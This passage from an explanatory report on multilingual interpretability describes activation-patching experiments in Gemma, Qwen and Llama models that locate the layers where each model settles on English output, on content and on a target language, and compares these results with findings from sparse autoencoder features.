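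The models may still differ. Karne also found less overlap in a Llama model than in a Gemma model, although the gap was much smaller and the dictionaries again differed. To test whether the models or the dictionaries explain the gap, researchers could train dictionaries of the same type on equal amounts of text, normalise the activations consistently, and compare two solutions in one language with two in different languages. They could also run an experiment that needs no dictionary.

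### The layers where the model settles on a language

Qian and Scherrer ran such an experiment in Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, copying whole activation vectors between prompts. They looked for content that a model handled well in one language or translation direction and badly in another, then copied the vector at the last token of the successful prompt into the other prompt, one layer at a time. For comparison, they also copied a vector from an unrelated example and an average over many examples. If all three work equally well, the vector supplies something general, such as the choice of language. If only the matching vector works, it supplies content.

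In Gemma, copying a vector from a prompt for translation into English had little effect before layer 15. At layer 16, it made most outputs English, and a vector from an unrelated example worked just as well as one from the matching example. The example's content began to matter at layer 17. In a four-choice reading test, copying the matching vector gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with a vector from another question stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

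Languages other than English took effect later, mostly around layers 22 to 24, and less reliably. Copying could change the output from Khmer to Chinese in up to 44% of cases, but from Ukrainian to Russian in only 8%. The order was the same in all three models:

| Model | English output | Content | Closely related target languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 18 | 19 | 28 |
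| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The numbers are the layers at which each effect begins. The changes were more gradual in Llama, but no difference here is close to the gap between 4% and 96% in the comparison of shared features. The two experiments measure different things, so this is only indirect evidence that the dictionaries caused that gap.

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early switch as a default towards English that the model later overrides. Gemma's intermediate predictions support this for at least one pair of languages. When the model translated from English into Nynorsk, a form of Norwegian, the probability of English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the end. But the experiments cover only the last token of the prompt, and other tokens may carry information about the target language earlier.

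A handful of SAE features could not reproduce Gemma's switch to English, although copying the whole vector did. For pairs of closely related languages such as Ukrainian and Russian, the 50 most relevant features at layers 24 and 25 accounted for 91% to 95% of the difference, but changing the language features did not change the output language. Copying the whole vector hardly changed it either, so the features did not cause the failure. A feature can therefore represent a language clearly at a layer where changing it no longer affects the output language.

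What a set of features does can also change from one layer to the next. Qian and Scherrer kept only the features that were active in at least 90% of the examples for a pair of translation directions. At layer 16, the remaining vector produced better English translations than the full one, scoring 4.6 points higher on overlap with a reference translation. At layer 17, where content begins to matter, it scored 3.6 points lower.

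Brinkmann and colleagues compared grammar features at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. If the layer map for Llama 3.1 8B also applies to that model, layer 16 comes after content becomes available at layer 14 and well before the model selects a specific target language at layer 24. "Plural" could be largely shared at layer 16 because the model has not yet computed how to express it in French or Turkish. The same comparison at layer 26 might find less overlap, or features that recur in both languages but make different endings more likely in each.
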